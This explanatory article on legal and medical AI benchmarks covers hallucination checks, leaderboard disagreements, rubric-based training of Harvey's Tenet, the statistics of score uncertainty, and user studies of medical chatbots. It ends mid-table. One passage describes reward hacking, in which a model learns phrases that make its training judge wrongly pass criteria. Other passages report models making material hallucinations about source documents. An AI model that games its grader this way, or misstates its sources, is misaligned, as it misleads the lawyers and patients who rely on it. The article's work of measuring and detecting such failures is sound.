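A rubric lists what an answer should contain, so an invented contract clause may go unpenalized if no criterion covers it. In its second version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis therefore checks every piece of work against the source documents. It classes a hallucination as material if it would mislead a reader on a point of substance, and as minor if it is a real error unlikely to affect the legal interpretation. One material hallucination reduces the task's score to zero, even if every judge marked every criterion as met. Artificial Analysis added the check with Harvey, whose studies with legal professionals had found that hallucinations strongly influence which answers lawyers prefer.

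Muse Spark 1.3 shows why the check is needed. A law firm choosing a model by criterion pass rate might well have picked this one, which met 96.0% of criteria, the highest rate among the top fifteen entries on the leaderboard. But the model made an average of 1.68 material hallucinations per task, and its score of 8.9% put it tenth.

The two leaderboards rank some models in opposite orders. Muse Wonder scored 23.75% to GPT-6.2 Astra's 16.25% on Vals AI's leaderboard, but 10.0% to Astra's 15.0% on Artificial Analysis's. The hallucination check is the obvious explanation, since Muse Wonder averaged 0.89 material hallucinations per task and Astra averaged 0.06.

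A rough calculation can test this. If hallucinations were spread over tasks at random, with an average of *m* per task, the share of tasks without any would be e⁻ᵐ. Muse Wonder averages 0.89 per task, so its share would be e⁻⁰·⁸⁹, or 41%. If it otherwise passed as many tasks as on Vals AI's leaderboard, the check would reduce its score to 41% of 23.75%, or 9.8%. The next table gives the same calculation for nine models that appear on both leaderboards, using the maximum-effort result from Artificial Analysis where there are several.

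| Model | Vals AI score | Material hallucinations per task | Predicted score after the check | Artificial Analysis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder | 23.8% | 0.89 | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 23.3% | 0.62 | 12.6% | 13.1% |
| Qwen 4 Max | 21.3% | 0.36 | 14.8% | 9.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 18.3% | 0.74 | 8.7% | 9.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.3% | 0.06 | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 12.1% | 0.05 | 11.5% | 11.1% |
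| GPT-6 Astra | 7.1% | 0.03 | 6.9% | 8.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.3% | 0.09 | 5.7% | 6.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5.0% | 0.75 | 2.4% | 7.2% |

Five of the nine predictions are within one point of the actual score, including those for Muse Wonder and GPT-6.2 Astra. The check alone could therefore explain why these two models switched places.

The hallucination check can't account for the results of Qwen 4 Max and Claude Fable 5.2, which are both about five points from the prediction. Qwen met 95.7% of criteria on Vals AI's leaderboard but 91.2% on Artificial Analysis's. The check doesn't affect the criterion pass rate, so some other difference between the leaderboards must have lowered it. The check also can't raise a score, yet Fable scored higher on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard despite its many hallucinations.

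Some of the good predictions may also be luck, because hallucinations are probably not spread at random. If they were, an average of 1.68 per task would leave only 19% of Muse Spark 1.3's work free of them, and it would have had to meet every criterion on almost half of that work to score 8.9%. More likely, some of its memos contained several hallucinations and more than 19% contained none. Scoring the same answers with the same judges, with and without the check, would measure the check's effect directly.

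The other differences between the leaderboards could easily move a score by several points. One is how long a model reasons before it acts. On Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 8.1% at medium effort and 15.0% at maximum effort. Another is the agent software. On APEX-Agents, a different benchmark of professional work, Harvey found that its own software raised Kimi K3's score on the legal tasks from the published 58.8% to 67.5%. Claude Fable 5's score also rose, but GPT-5.6 Sol's fell, so changing the software can reorder models even when the tasks and the judge stay the same.

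Self-preference is a less likely explanation for the rankings. The top five models on Vals AI's leaderboard come from Google and Meta, and neither company made either of its two judges. The top three entries on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard are from OpenAI, which made one of the three judges there. But Artificial Analysis found little self-preference, and it averages the three judges' scores to limit any bias.

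The hallucination counts need more scrutiny than the judges' verdicts because they divide sharply by developer. Among the top fifteen entries, all eight from OpenAI have between 0.03 and 0.09 material hallucinations per task, and all seven from other developers have between 0.36 and 1.68. OpenAI's models may stick more closely to the source documents, but the check might also miss the kind of error they make or flag other models' reasonable inferences as hallucinations. Lawyers could test this by reviewing samples of flagged statements and unflagged work without knowing which model wrote them. Since one flag removes all credit for a task, an error in the check affects the score as much as a judge's error on a dealbreaker.

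### Repairs to the benchmark

Since the first results, Harvey has removed 17 impossible criteria from the private tasks and replaced a source document that didn't match its task, according to Vals AI. If the private rubrics are about as long as the public ones, those 17 were only 0.2% of the criteria, and removing them would barely change an average score. But under an all-pass rule, a single impossible criterion makes the whole task impossible to pass. Even a perfect agent could have passed only 103 of the 120 tasks (86%) if each of the 17 was in a different task, or 119 (99%) if they were all in the same one.

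Another fault was in the software that converted Word files into text for the judges. It didn't preserve tracked changes, which lawyers often use to show the other side their edits to a contract. An agent could therefore revise a contract perfectly and still fail every criterion about its changes. Vals AI found the fault while running the benchmark and corrected it in Harvey's public code.

The v1.1 update fixed several similar problems. Judges can now read comments in Word files, and they receive work the agent saved in some folders that the old software didn't recognise. The software also retries calls to a judge that fail because of technical errors. Before the update, a better judge would have made the same false fails because it wouldn't have received the evidence either.

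Builders can find such faults by having lawyers open the original files when they check the judge's verdicts. If the lawyers receive the text prepared for the judge, they will miss the same tracked changes and agree with its mistakes. Builders can also look for criteria that every model fails, since these may be impossible to meet or may depend on something missing from the judge's input.

The repairs make it hard to say how much of the rise from 7.1% in May to 27.08% in November is due to better models. Vals AI reran every model for v1.1 and warns against comparing the results with those from the earlier version. Because Vals AI made about a dozen changes at once, the new scores don't show how much each repair contributed.

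### Does training on rubrics produce better legal work?

Harvey also trains models on tasks like those in the benchmark. In August 2026, it announced Tenet, a version of Kimi K3 that it had trained on about 1,750 legal tasks. The model attempted each task eight times, and Kimi 2.6 graded every attempt against the task's rubric. An attempt earned a higher reward for meeting more criteria and solving more of the legal issues, with a bonus for meeting every criterion. Training then made the model more likely to behave as it had in the higher-reward attempts.

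Plushcap's *Post-training Kimi K3 with Harvey for long-horizon legal work*, a summary of the announcement by Harvey's training partner, reports that Tenet passed 19.7% of the private tasks and Kimi K3 passed 10.8%. These scores aren't fully comparable, because Harvey ran Tenet itself, with an added tool that lets the agent declare its work finished, but took the scores for untrained models from Vals AI. On Vals AI's v1.1, which includes both this tool and the repairs, Kimi K3 scored 12.92%. The training still seems to have helped a lot, but its effect may be closer to 7 points than 9.

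In November 2026, Harvey reported a score of 30.3% after further training, about 3 points above the best model on Vals AI's leaderboard. How much the training contributed depends on the model's starting score. On that leaderboard, Muse Spark Open scores 25.00% without any training by Harvey, while Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scores 3.75%. Reaching 30.3% would be a gain of about 5 points for Muse Spark Open and about 27 points for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

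A model can raise its score in this way without doing better legal work. If a certain phrase makes the training judge wrongly pass a criterion, the model gets the same reward as if it had met the criterion, and over thousands of attempts it may learn to produce such phrases. It may also learn what Harvey's rubrics usually require, such as a severity rating for each risk, and include it whether or not the client needs it. New private tasks wouldn't expose this if the same organisation wrote the rubrics in the same style.

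Some evidence suggests that Tenet learned more than that. It improved on two legal benchmarks outside its training, APEX-Agents and Redline Bench, which have their own rubrics. APEX-Agents also uses a different judge, Gemini 3 Flash. Tenet's APEX-Agents score should be compared with the 67.5% that Kimi K3 scored in Harvey's software, not the published 58.8%, so that the software's contribution isn't counted as an effect of training. Harvey reports that the gains came mostly from more detailed answers and better citations. Lawyers value these, but they are also easy to reward with a rubric.

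On the harder questions in PRBench, the law and finance benchmark by Akyürek and colleagues, the trained model met 36.8% of criteria and the original met 36.0%. Harvey describes the difference as not statistically significant. PRBench mostly tests professional advice, while Harvey was training the model to work through files, so the result doesn't mean that the training failed. It does suggest that the gains are limited to working through files.

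Software can also provide benefits that a model fails to learn. In *GRPO Didn't Pass the Bar (But the Harness Did)*, Nguyen and Reilly built specialised legal software around a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, and tried to train the model to work the same way without it. The software improved the results on Harvey's benchmark, but the training did not. The model was far smaller than Kimi K3, so this is weak evidence about Tenet, but it is another reason to test the trained and untrained models with the same software.

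A change in how the trained model does its work would be better evidence of real improvement than a higher score. In May, Grupen and colleagues found that agents that checked and then revised their drafts scored 1.5 points higher on average, a large difference when the best model scored 7.1%. This is only a correlation, but checking a draft against the contracts is useful whatever the rubric requires. If the trained model does this more often than the original, its gains are more likely to carry over to a law firm's own files.

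The biggest gap in the evidence concerns hallucinations. The reward that Harvey describes has no general penalty for false statements, so an invented clause lowers it only if a criterion covers that point. Muse Spark 1.3 meets 96% of criteria but still misleads the reader more than once per task. A model trained to meet more criteria could therefore mislead readers more often even as its score rises. Harvey could test this by running the trained and untrained models through Artificial Analysis's check.

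In the best test, lawyers who had no part in writing the rubrics would compare memos by both models on new matters, without knowing which model wrote which, and check the statements against the files. The memos would need to be about the same length, because lawyers in JudgmentBench tended to prefer longer answers. The lawyers would also grade some memos against the rubric, to find out whether the judge gives more false passes to the trained model's work. If it does, correcting both scores with the same error rates would leave part of the false gain in place.

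## Repeated runs and the uncertainty of a score

The best model passed 27% of the Legal Agent Benchmark's 120 private tasks, but with slightly different luck it might have passed 22% or 32%. Luck affects a score in three ways. In a housing benchmark, for example, the lawyers who wrote it could have chosen other questions, the model could have answered a tenant's question differently, and the judge could have given a different verdict on the same answer.

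A builder can measure the judge's variation by storing one answer per task and having the judge grade it several times. To measure the model's variation, the builder has the model attempt each task several times and subtracts the variation due to the judge. Bootstrapping simulates a new choice of questions by drawing 120 tasks at random from the existing 120, so that some repeat and others are left out, and recalculating the score. The spread of the scores over thousands of draws estimates how much the score could have differed by chance. This includes chance variation in the answers and verdicts, which is already in the task results.

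### The error in a single score

The usual starting point is the work of Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, who treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample of all the questions that its builder might have asked. Some questions are harder than others, so a model's chance of success varies between questions. Its results also vary within a question, because it may pass on one run and fail on the next. With *n* questions and *K* runs of each:

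*variance of the score = (between-question variance + within-question variance / K) / n*

The square root of this variance is the standard error. The score plus or minus about two standard errors gives a 95% interval.

When tasks are marked pass or fail, the two variances add up to *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the pass rate. For a pass rate of 27%, that is 0.27 × 0.73 = 0.197. With one run of 120 tasks, the standard error is √(0.197 / 120), or 4.1 points, and the 95% interval runs from 19% to 35%. The error bars on Vals AI's chart extend one standard error each way, so a reader has to double them to get a 95% interval.

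If half the variance is within questions, more runs and more tasks have these effects:

| Runs per task | Standard error with 120 tasks | Standard error with 240 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 points | 2.9 points |
| 2 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Unlimited | 2.9 | 2.0 |

With 120 tasks, repeated runs cannot bring the standard error below 2.9 points, because they give no information about tasks the lawyers left out. Doubling the number of tasks and running each one once reduces the standard error as much as unlimited runs of the original 120.

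One run is enough to calculate the standard error, but estimating how much of the variance is within questions takes at least two. If a model passes a question on 4 of 5 runs, the estimated within-question variance for that question is 0.8 × 0.2 × 5/4 = 0.2. The builder then averages these estimates over all questions.

So far, the within-question variance has included the judge's. To separate them, let *M* be the number of times the judge grades each answer:

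*variance of the score = (between-question variance + answer variance / K + judge variance / (K × M)) / n*

Suppose differences between answers to the same task account for 40% of the total variance in the example, and differences between the judge's verdicts on the same answer account for 10%. Grading one answer per task five times reduces the standard error from 4.1 to 3.9 points. Grading five new answers once each reduces it to 3.1, because each new answer also gets a new verdict, so averaging reduces both sources of variation. Regrading is therefore useful for measuring the judge's variation, but it does little to make the score more precise.

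Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, as a way to reduce the variation with less computation. At a temperature of zero, a model that would otherwise get one true/false question right 60% of the time and another 40% will always get the first right and the second wrong. The variance within questions disappears, but the variance between them grows. The score also describes the model at a setting that users may not have.

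These formulas also become less reliable with few questions. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated benchmarks with known true scores. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. If a model passes all five tasks in a practice area, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 57% to 100%. If a model passes 27% of 120 tasks, the Wilson interval runs from 20% to 36%, which is close to the usual interval.

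### More runs or more questions

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times each on 99 programming problems. On average, a model got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems, which left little variation for repetition to average out. Even unlimited runs would have narrowed the interval around the median model's score by only 14%, and the largest reduction for any model would have been 23%. These results come from runs at a low temperature, 0.3, and repetition would help more on a benchmark with more problems of medium difficulty.

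Professional tasks show a similar pattern. In *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), eight models attempted 480 tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law eight times each. The best model at the time, Gemini 3 Flash, passed 24.0%, with a 95% interval of ±3.3 points. By the formula above, a single run would have given about ±3.8. The seven extra runs narrowed the interval about as much as adding 160 tasks and running every task once would have. This also implies that roughly 30% of the variance came from differences between runs of the same task.

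Which option is better depends on what each costs. Zhou and colleagues derive the number of runs that gives the smallest error for a fixed budget:

*best number of runs = √((within-question variance / between-question variance) × (cost of a question / cost of a run))*

Suppose the two variances are equal, a legal task costs $1,000 to write and review, and a run costs $10, about what Vals AI reports for Gemini 4 Argon. The best number of runs per task is then √100 = 10, though 5 or 20 runs would widen the interval by only 2% for the same money. A leaderboard with 40 models pays for each task once but has to run it on every model, so each repeat costs $400 and the best number falls to √2.5, or about 1.6. A company testing its own model should therefore repeat runs more than a public leaderboard should, if both only want a precise average.

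Counting repeated runs as extra questions gives the wrong standard error. Five runs of 120 tasks give 600 results, and treating these as independent gives a standard error of 1.8 points, when the correct figure is 3.1 for a score meant to apply beyond these tasks. Zhou and colleagues found that this mistake made intervals about half as wide as they should have been. If a reader cares only about these 120 tasks, the choice of questions adds no uncertainty, and the correct standard error is 1.3 points.

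### Related questions

The formulas assume that each question is a separate draw. If a housing benchmark has 120 questions based on only 10 tenancy agreements, a model that misreads one agreement may fail all 12 of its questions. The variance then increases by this factor, where *m* is the number of questions per group and *r* is the correlation between results in the same group:

*variance multiplier = 1 + (m − 1) × r*

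This is the same correction that reduced nine judges to about two independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 1 + 11 × 0.2 = 3.2, so the 120 questions give about as much information as 38 independent ones. The standard error rises from 4.1 to 7.3 points.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which use the benchmark's own results to estimate how related questions affect a score's uncertainty. On a reading test with several questions per passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured the effect directly on school mathematics problems made from templates. Over repeated draws of 100 problems, the score's standard deviation was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. With 10 templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the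 true score only about half the time. Coding tasks from the same software project were much less alike, with a typical correlation of 0.03 to 0.04.

Clustered standard errors are too small when there are few groups. With 10 templates, 95% intervals computed by resampling whole templates contained the true score only 85% of the time. Qiu proposes estimating the correlation from earlier results instead. On the coding benchmark, results from ten earlier systems were usually enough to predict how much grouping would increase the error for a typical new system.

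The confidence intervals in APEX-Agents may need such a correction. Its 480 tasks come from 33 simulated projects, and tasks in the same project share a set of files, but Vidgen and colleagues calculated the intervals by resampling individual tasks. If scores on tasks in the same project had a correlation of 0.1, the interval of ±3.3 points would widen to about ±5 points.

Some groupings of tasks don't add to the uncertainty of a score. The Legal Agent Benchmark has exactly five private tasks in each practice area, so it can't end up with too many tasks from an easy area by chance. Qiu found that fixing the mix of subjects and difficulty levels in this way removed the extra variation on a mathematics benchmark.

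### Comparing two models

Two models that attempt the same tasks share the luck of which tasks the builder chose. Miller therefore recommends a paired comparison, which uses the difference between the models' results on each task. In this invented example, model A passes 32 of 120 tasks and model B passes 24:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 18 | 14 |
| A fails | 6 | 82 |

Model A leads by 6.7 points. If the models had taken different sets of 120 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be 5.4 points. With pairing, it is 3.7, because the models tend to pass the same tasks. The general formula is:

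*SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)*

SE_A and SE_B are the two models' standard errors, and *r* is the correlation between their results on the same tasks, about 0.55 here.

The lead could still be due to chance. Only the 20 tasks on which the models' results differ help show which model is better, and these split 14 to 6. Twenty coin tosses give a split at least that uneven 12% of the time. This calculation is called McNemar's test. Vidgen and colleagues used it, adjusting for the number of pairs they compared, and found no significant difference between Gemini 3 Flash, at 24.0%, and GPT-5.2, at 23.0%.

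In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) made paired comparisons of many models and found that, with one run per question, the standard error of the difference between two models is roughly the standard error of a single model's score. In the example, these are 3.7 and 4.0 points, respectively. By this rule of thumb, a lead on 120 tasks at a pass rate of about 27% has to exceed 8 points to be significant, and the top model on Vals AI's legal leaderboard isn't clearly ahead of any of the next seven. The rule comes from tests with right and wrong answers, mostly in coding and mathematics, so it is only a first check for legal work.

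Wang also found that averaging several runs makes paired comparisons much more sensitive. On a coding test with 164 questions, two models that each get about half right must differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be significant. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over many runs reduces it to between 2 and 4. Zhou and colleagues found that repetition does little to reduce the uncertainty of one model's score. It helps more in paired comparisons because pairing cancels most of the variation in difficulty between questions, so more of the remaining variation comes from randomness in the answers, which averaging reduces. Wang found more of this randomness at temperatures of 0.7 to 1 than at low ones.

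Benchmark builders should therefore add questions if they want to know how well one model handles a whole field. More runs are more useful for comparing two similar models on a fixed set of tasks, such as the trained and untrained versions of Harvey's model. In Miller's example with 198 questions, increasing the number of runs from one to ten reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Even with perfectly consistent answers, detecting a 3-point difference would take about 970 questions, and few specialist benchmarks are that large.

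### Average, best and worst results

An average pass rate of 80% can describe a model that always solves four tasks in five or one that solves every task four times in five. The difference matters if people will use the model repeatedly. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k, the chance that a model succeeds on all of *k* runs. Coding researchers already used pass@k, the chance that it succeeds at least once. If a model solves a task 80% of the time and its runs are independent:

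| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 0.8 | 80% |
| At least once in five runs (pass@5) | 1 − 0.2⁵ | 99.97% |
| All five runs (pass^5) | 0.8⁵ | 33% |

For a model that always solves four-fifths of the tasks and never solves the rest, all three measures would be 80%.

Each measure suits a different use. The average is relevant to a tenant who asks once. Pass@k is relevant to a lawyer who requests several drafts and keeps the best, provided the lawyer can tell which one is right. An advice service that answers the same question for many tenants needs a high pass^k.

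If *c* of a task's *N* runs succeed, pass^k is the share of all possible sets of *k* runs that contain only successes. With 8 successes in 10 runs, 56 of the 252 possible sets of five qualify, or 22%. Raising the observed 80% success rate to the fifth power instead gives 33%. That method overestimates on average because the true rate may be above or below 80%.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran business agents 20 times on each of 507 tasks and used the simpler calculation, which gave GPT-5.2 a pass^20 of 11.75%. The model succeeded on all 20 runs for only 44 tasks, or 8.7%. The main finding, that one success doesn't show reliability, holds with either calculation. Kimi K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once, but its pass^20 was only 17.6%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth by average success and second by pass^20, so a buyer who needs consistent results might choose a different model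 from one who looks only at the average.

In APEX-Agents, Gemini 3 Flash passed 24.0% of tasks on average. Over eight runs, it passed 36.7% of tasks at least once and 13.4% every time. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both averaged 18.4%, but Claude Opus 4.5 passed 8.8% of tasks in all eight runs, while Gemini 3 Pro passed 6.5%. Newer models score much higher on average, but that doesn't by itself make them more consistent.

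Judge errors compound over runs, as they do over criteria in an all-pass score. If a judge wrongly fails 2% of successful attempts at random, a model that always succeeds will score only 85% on pass^8. If it wrongly passes 5% of failed attempts at random, a model that never succeeds will score 34% on pass@8.

For rubric scores with partial credit, the equivalent of pass^k is worst-of-k, the lowest score among *k* answers, averaged over repeated draws. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Action Gap by Evaluating LLMs in Dynamic Dental Clinical Scenarios* (2026), a model answered each of 74 dental cases ten times. For each case, the researchers repeatedly drew *k* of the ten scores and kept the lowest, then averaged the results over all cases. If four answers to the tenant score 100%, 80%, 80% and 40%, their average is 75%, the worst-of-two score is 60% and the worst-of-four score is 40%.

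HealthBench, the medical chat benchmark, also uses worst-of-k. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that performance on it dropped by a third in the worst case. Part of such a drop may come from the judge, since taking the lowest score also favors harsh grading. Benchmark builders can reduce this effect by grading each answer several times and averaging the grades before picking the lowest.

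Even pass^k can miss inconsistent behaviour. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran two small models five times on 50 tasks in a simulated hospital record system. A fixed program graded the runs, so none of the variation came from a judge. The pass/fail verdict changed between runs on 5 to 21 of the 50 tasks, depending on the model and temperature. In the most variable set-up, the model ordered a test, drug or other service on 43 tasks, and its orders differed between runs on all of them. On 28 tasks it recorded a different code, dose or laboratory measurement. Yet the benchmark marked 22 of the 43 tasks as failed in every run. The models had only 4 and 8 billion parameters, so these rates are a poor guide to leading models. Developers can still compare actions across runs in the same way for any agent whose actions are recorded.

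### How much repeated grading varies

AI judges repeat their verdicts far more consistently when they grade against narrow criteria than when they judge broad preferences. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 graded 30 answers about computer code five times, using criteria that each tested one requirement, and gave the same verdict all five times on 99.2% of 510 items. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two older and smaller models chose the better of two answers, and their verdicts flipped about 14% of the time on average. The median question had a flip rate of only 4% to 6%, so a minority of questions accounted for most of the flips. The judges in the two studies also differed in strength, so the type of grading task may not explain the whole gap.

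Verdicts tend to flip between runs on borderline cases. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested a specialised grading model that outputs the probability that a criterion is met. Over five passes, its verdict changed only on items with an average probability between 40% and 60%. Its accuracy on 59 HealthBench items had a standard deviation of 0.76 points between passes. A language model judge in the same study was less stable, with consistent verdicts on 71 of 82 items.

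Small variations can still matter when models have similar scores. In *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, a judge graded samples of 200 answers ten times. The uncertainty was small compared with the gap between the best and worst models, but about as large as the gap between neighbours in the ranking.

*Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) separated the variation in answers from the variation in grading. Three AI products each answered 120 expert questions about business documents three times, and a panel of three judges graded every set of answers three times.

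| Product | Score | Standard deviation between answer sets | Standard deviation between gradings | Published 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 59.35% | 0.45 points | 0.15 points | ±1.11 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56.83% | 0.25 | 0.15 | ±0.61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.75% | 0.37 | 0.18 | ±0.91 |

For every product, the answers varied more than the grading, so Shaik and colleagues sensibly advise collecting more answers before adding more grading. Both kinds of variation are small because each score averages 5,414 verdicts, and each verdict is a majority of three.

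The published intervals don't include the uncertainty from the choice of questions. If a product's scores on the 120 questions had a standard deviation of 20 points, this alone would add a standard error of 20 / √120 = 1.8 points, or about ±3.6 at 95%. GPT-5.5's lead of 2.5 points over Claude is good evidence that it did better on these 120 questions. Whether it would also lead on another 120 depends on how much the gap varied from question to question, which a paired comparison could measure.

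### What repetition cannot fix

Repeated grading by the same judge can't average out a consistent bias, so it gives a narrow interval around the wrong score. Two of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested were consistently biased. *CyclicJudge* (2026) compared five judges and found that constant differences in their severity accounted for more than 94% of the variance in MT-Bench scores when each question had one answer and one grading.

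More grading also can't settle a question that the rubric leaves open. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam essay that reached the correct result but omitted a decisive citation. The marking rules didn't specify whether the reasoning in such an answer was good or unusable. Three examiners gave the essay 1, 7 and 8 points, and three AI judges gave it between 5.5 and 6. All the AI judges identified the relevant section of the law in their explanations, so they hadn't overlooked the problem. Averaging more grades would make the score more precise, but the exam board would still have to decide how to mark such an answer.

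A model may also change after the test. Shaik and colleagues collected answers from the products' public websites between April 2 and May 18, 2026, and state that the scores describe the products during that period. A company can change the model, its hidden instructions or the way it reads files without changing the product's name, and repeated runs in April can't measure a change made in June. The judge can also change if the software always requests its latest version. Builders should record the exact versions and dates, and keep the graded answers. They can then regrade old answers with the current judge to check whether the judge has changed, and rerun some of the tasks to check whether the model has.

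## From benchmark scores to help for the public

Even a precise, unbiased score measures only a model's answers. Whether a tenant who asks a model for help gets her deposit back also depends on what she types and what she does with the reply.

### Five steps from a score to a benefit

For a high score on a tenancy benchmark to mean that a chatbot helps tenants, five things have to be true.

| Step | How it could fail for the tenant | Evidence needed |
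|---|---|---|
| The judge agrees with specialists | The judge passes an answer with the wrong deadline | Blind grading by housing lawyers of a sample of the same answers |
| The tasks resemble real questions | The benchmark question gives the date she moved out, but real tenants leave it out | A comparison with questions that tenants have sent to an advice service |
| Users supply the needed facts | She doesn't mention that the landlord sent her a list of damage | Tests with people who know the facts but not which ones matter |
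| Users understand the answer | She overlooks the exception in a long reply | Questions afterwards about what she would do and why |
| Users act on it well | She never sends the letter | Deposits recovered, compared with those of similar tenants without the chatbot |

Specialists can check the judge and the tasks on their own, but testing the other steps requires members of the public, which is slower and more expensive.

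Choosing the tasks is also hard, because a lawyer who writes a tenancy question will usually include the facts that decide the answer, while a tenant may only write that her landlord is ignoring her. Vals AI's *Immigration Bench* (2026) uses seven personas to vary who is asking its 262 expert-written questions. The best model scored 75.44% in late October 2026. Comparing its questions with an advice service's records would show how closely they match what people really ask.

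### When the public used the chatbots

The most detailed evidence on the steps that involve users comes from medicine. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study with 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care. The five options ranged from self-care at home to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each patient's symptoms.

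Participants imagined they were the patient, chose a level of care and named the medical conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three chatbots or to a control group, whose members could use anything they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each participant completed up to two scenarios, giving 600 responses per group. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

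| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

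The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies that it named one roughly 45% of the time. The four groups together chose the right level of care 43% of the time, and none of the chatbot groups differed significantly from the control group. With 600 responses per group, the study could easily have missed a true difference of 5 percentage points in either direction.

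A summary for the public by Bean and colleagues goes further than these results, concluding that people are better off with online searches or their own judgment. The study supports that conclusion for naming conditions, but it found no clear difference in choosing the level of care, which matters more to a patient's health.

The table also shows where information was lost. On average, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when they had the whole scenario, but only 69% of the time in conversation. The rate fell by at least another 34 points between the chatbot's messages and the participants' final answers. A better medical model would not necessarily prevent this second drop, because the chatbot had already named a relevant condition.

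Participants had trouble picking out the correct condition. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants named an average of 1.3 conditions, of which 39% were correct, so they did little better than choosing from the suggestions at random.

Some of the earlier loss came from what participants left out. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In nine of these, the participant never mentioned further symptoms. In another case, two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which together can indicate bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second person had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, though Bean and colleagues present the different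 advice as inconsistency in the model. A doctor would have asked about the onset, but a benchmark that includes it in every prompt can't test whether a chatbot would ask.

Ordinary benchmark scores did not predict these failures. The researchers tested the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users gave the right answer.

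Simulated users did not predict the real participants' results either. When GPT-4o played the patient, it named a relevant condition 61% of the time and chose the right level of care 57% of the time, well above the real participants. Simulated patients also did well at naming conditions in different scenarios from real people, and their success at choosing the level of care was only weakly related to real people's success. The simulated results varied far too little, with every attempt right or every attempt wrong in 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario. A benchmark with simulated users can therefore overstate how well people will do and mislead readers about which problems people will struggle with.

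The study has two important limits. Its data date from August to October 2024, so all three models are now old. The participants were also acting out scenarios. A person with a real headache can answer a follow-up question that the scenario doesn't cover, but may also be too frightened to read a long reply carefully.

### Evidence on newer models

Better models could help at several steps, for instance by asking for missing symptoms or giving one clear recommendation instead of several possible conditions. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but leave open whether the models' users will benefit.

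*CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of advice to patients about when to seek care, cites a 2026 study of ChatGPT Health, a consumer health tool. The tool recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. The study used written cases, so the errors did not come from users misunderstanding the advice.

*CARE-Bench* also gives an example from May 2026 in which GPT-5.5 replied to the message "I feel dizzy" without making it easy for a layperson to see what to do now. One example is not enough to tell how often this happens, but it shows why a benchmark should test whether users can find the recommended action. This is especially important because 36% of US adults had only basic health literacy or less in a survey published in 2006.

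Training in the subject doesn't remove the problem. Bean and colleagues describe an earlier study in which doctors with a language model diagnosed cases slightly better than doctors without one. But the model alone did better than either group, so the doctors who had it made little use of its help.

Researchers have also begun to test such systems in clinics. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) is set in a primary care clinic. A feasibility study can show whether the system works in a clinic's routine. To show that patients are better off, researchers need to compare them with patients who receive the usual care.

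### Questions about food assistance

Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) covers the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps more than 37 million low-income people in the United States buy food. Each state has its own version, which counties run in ten states, so the right answer often depends on where a person lives. Policy experts validated 459 questions and a rubric for each, with about six criteria per rubric. The published scores are the share of all criteria met across 230 of these questions.

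The main study, published in June 2026, tested models with and without web search, and with and without a conversation. A second model, GPT-5.5, played the person asking for help.

| | Average score without web search | Average score with web search |
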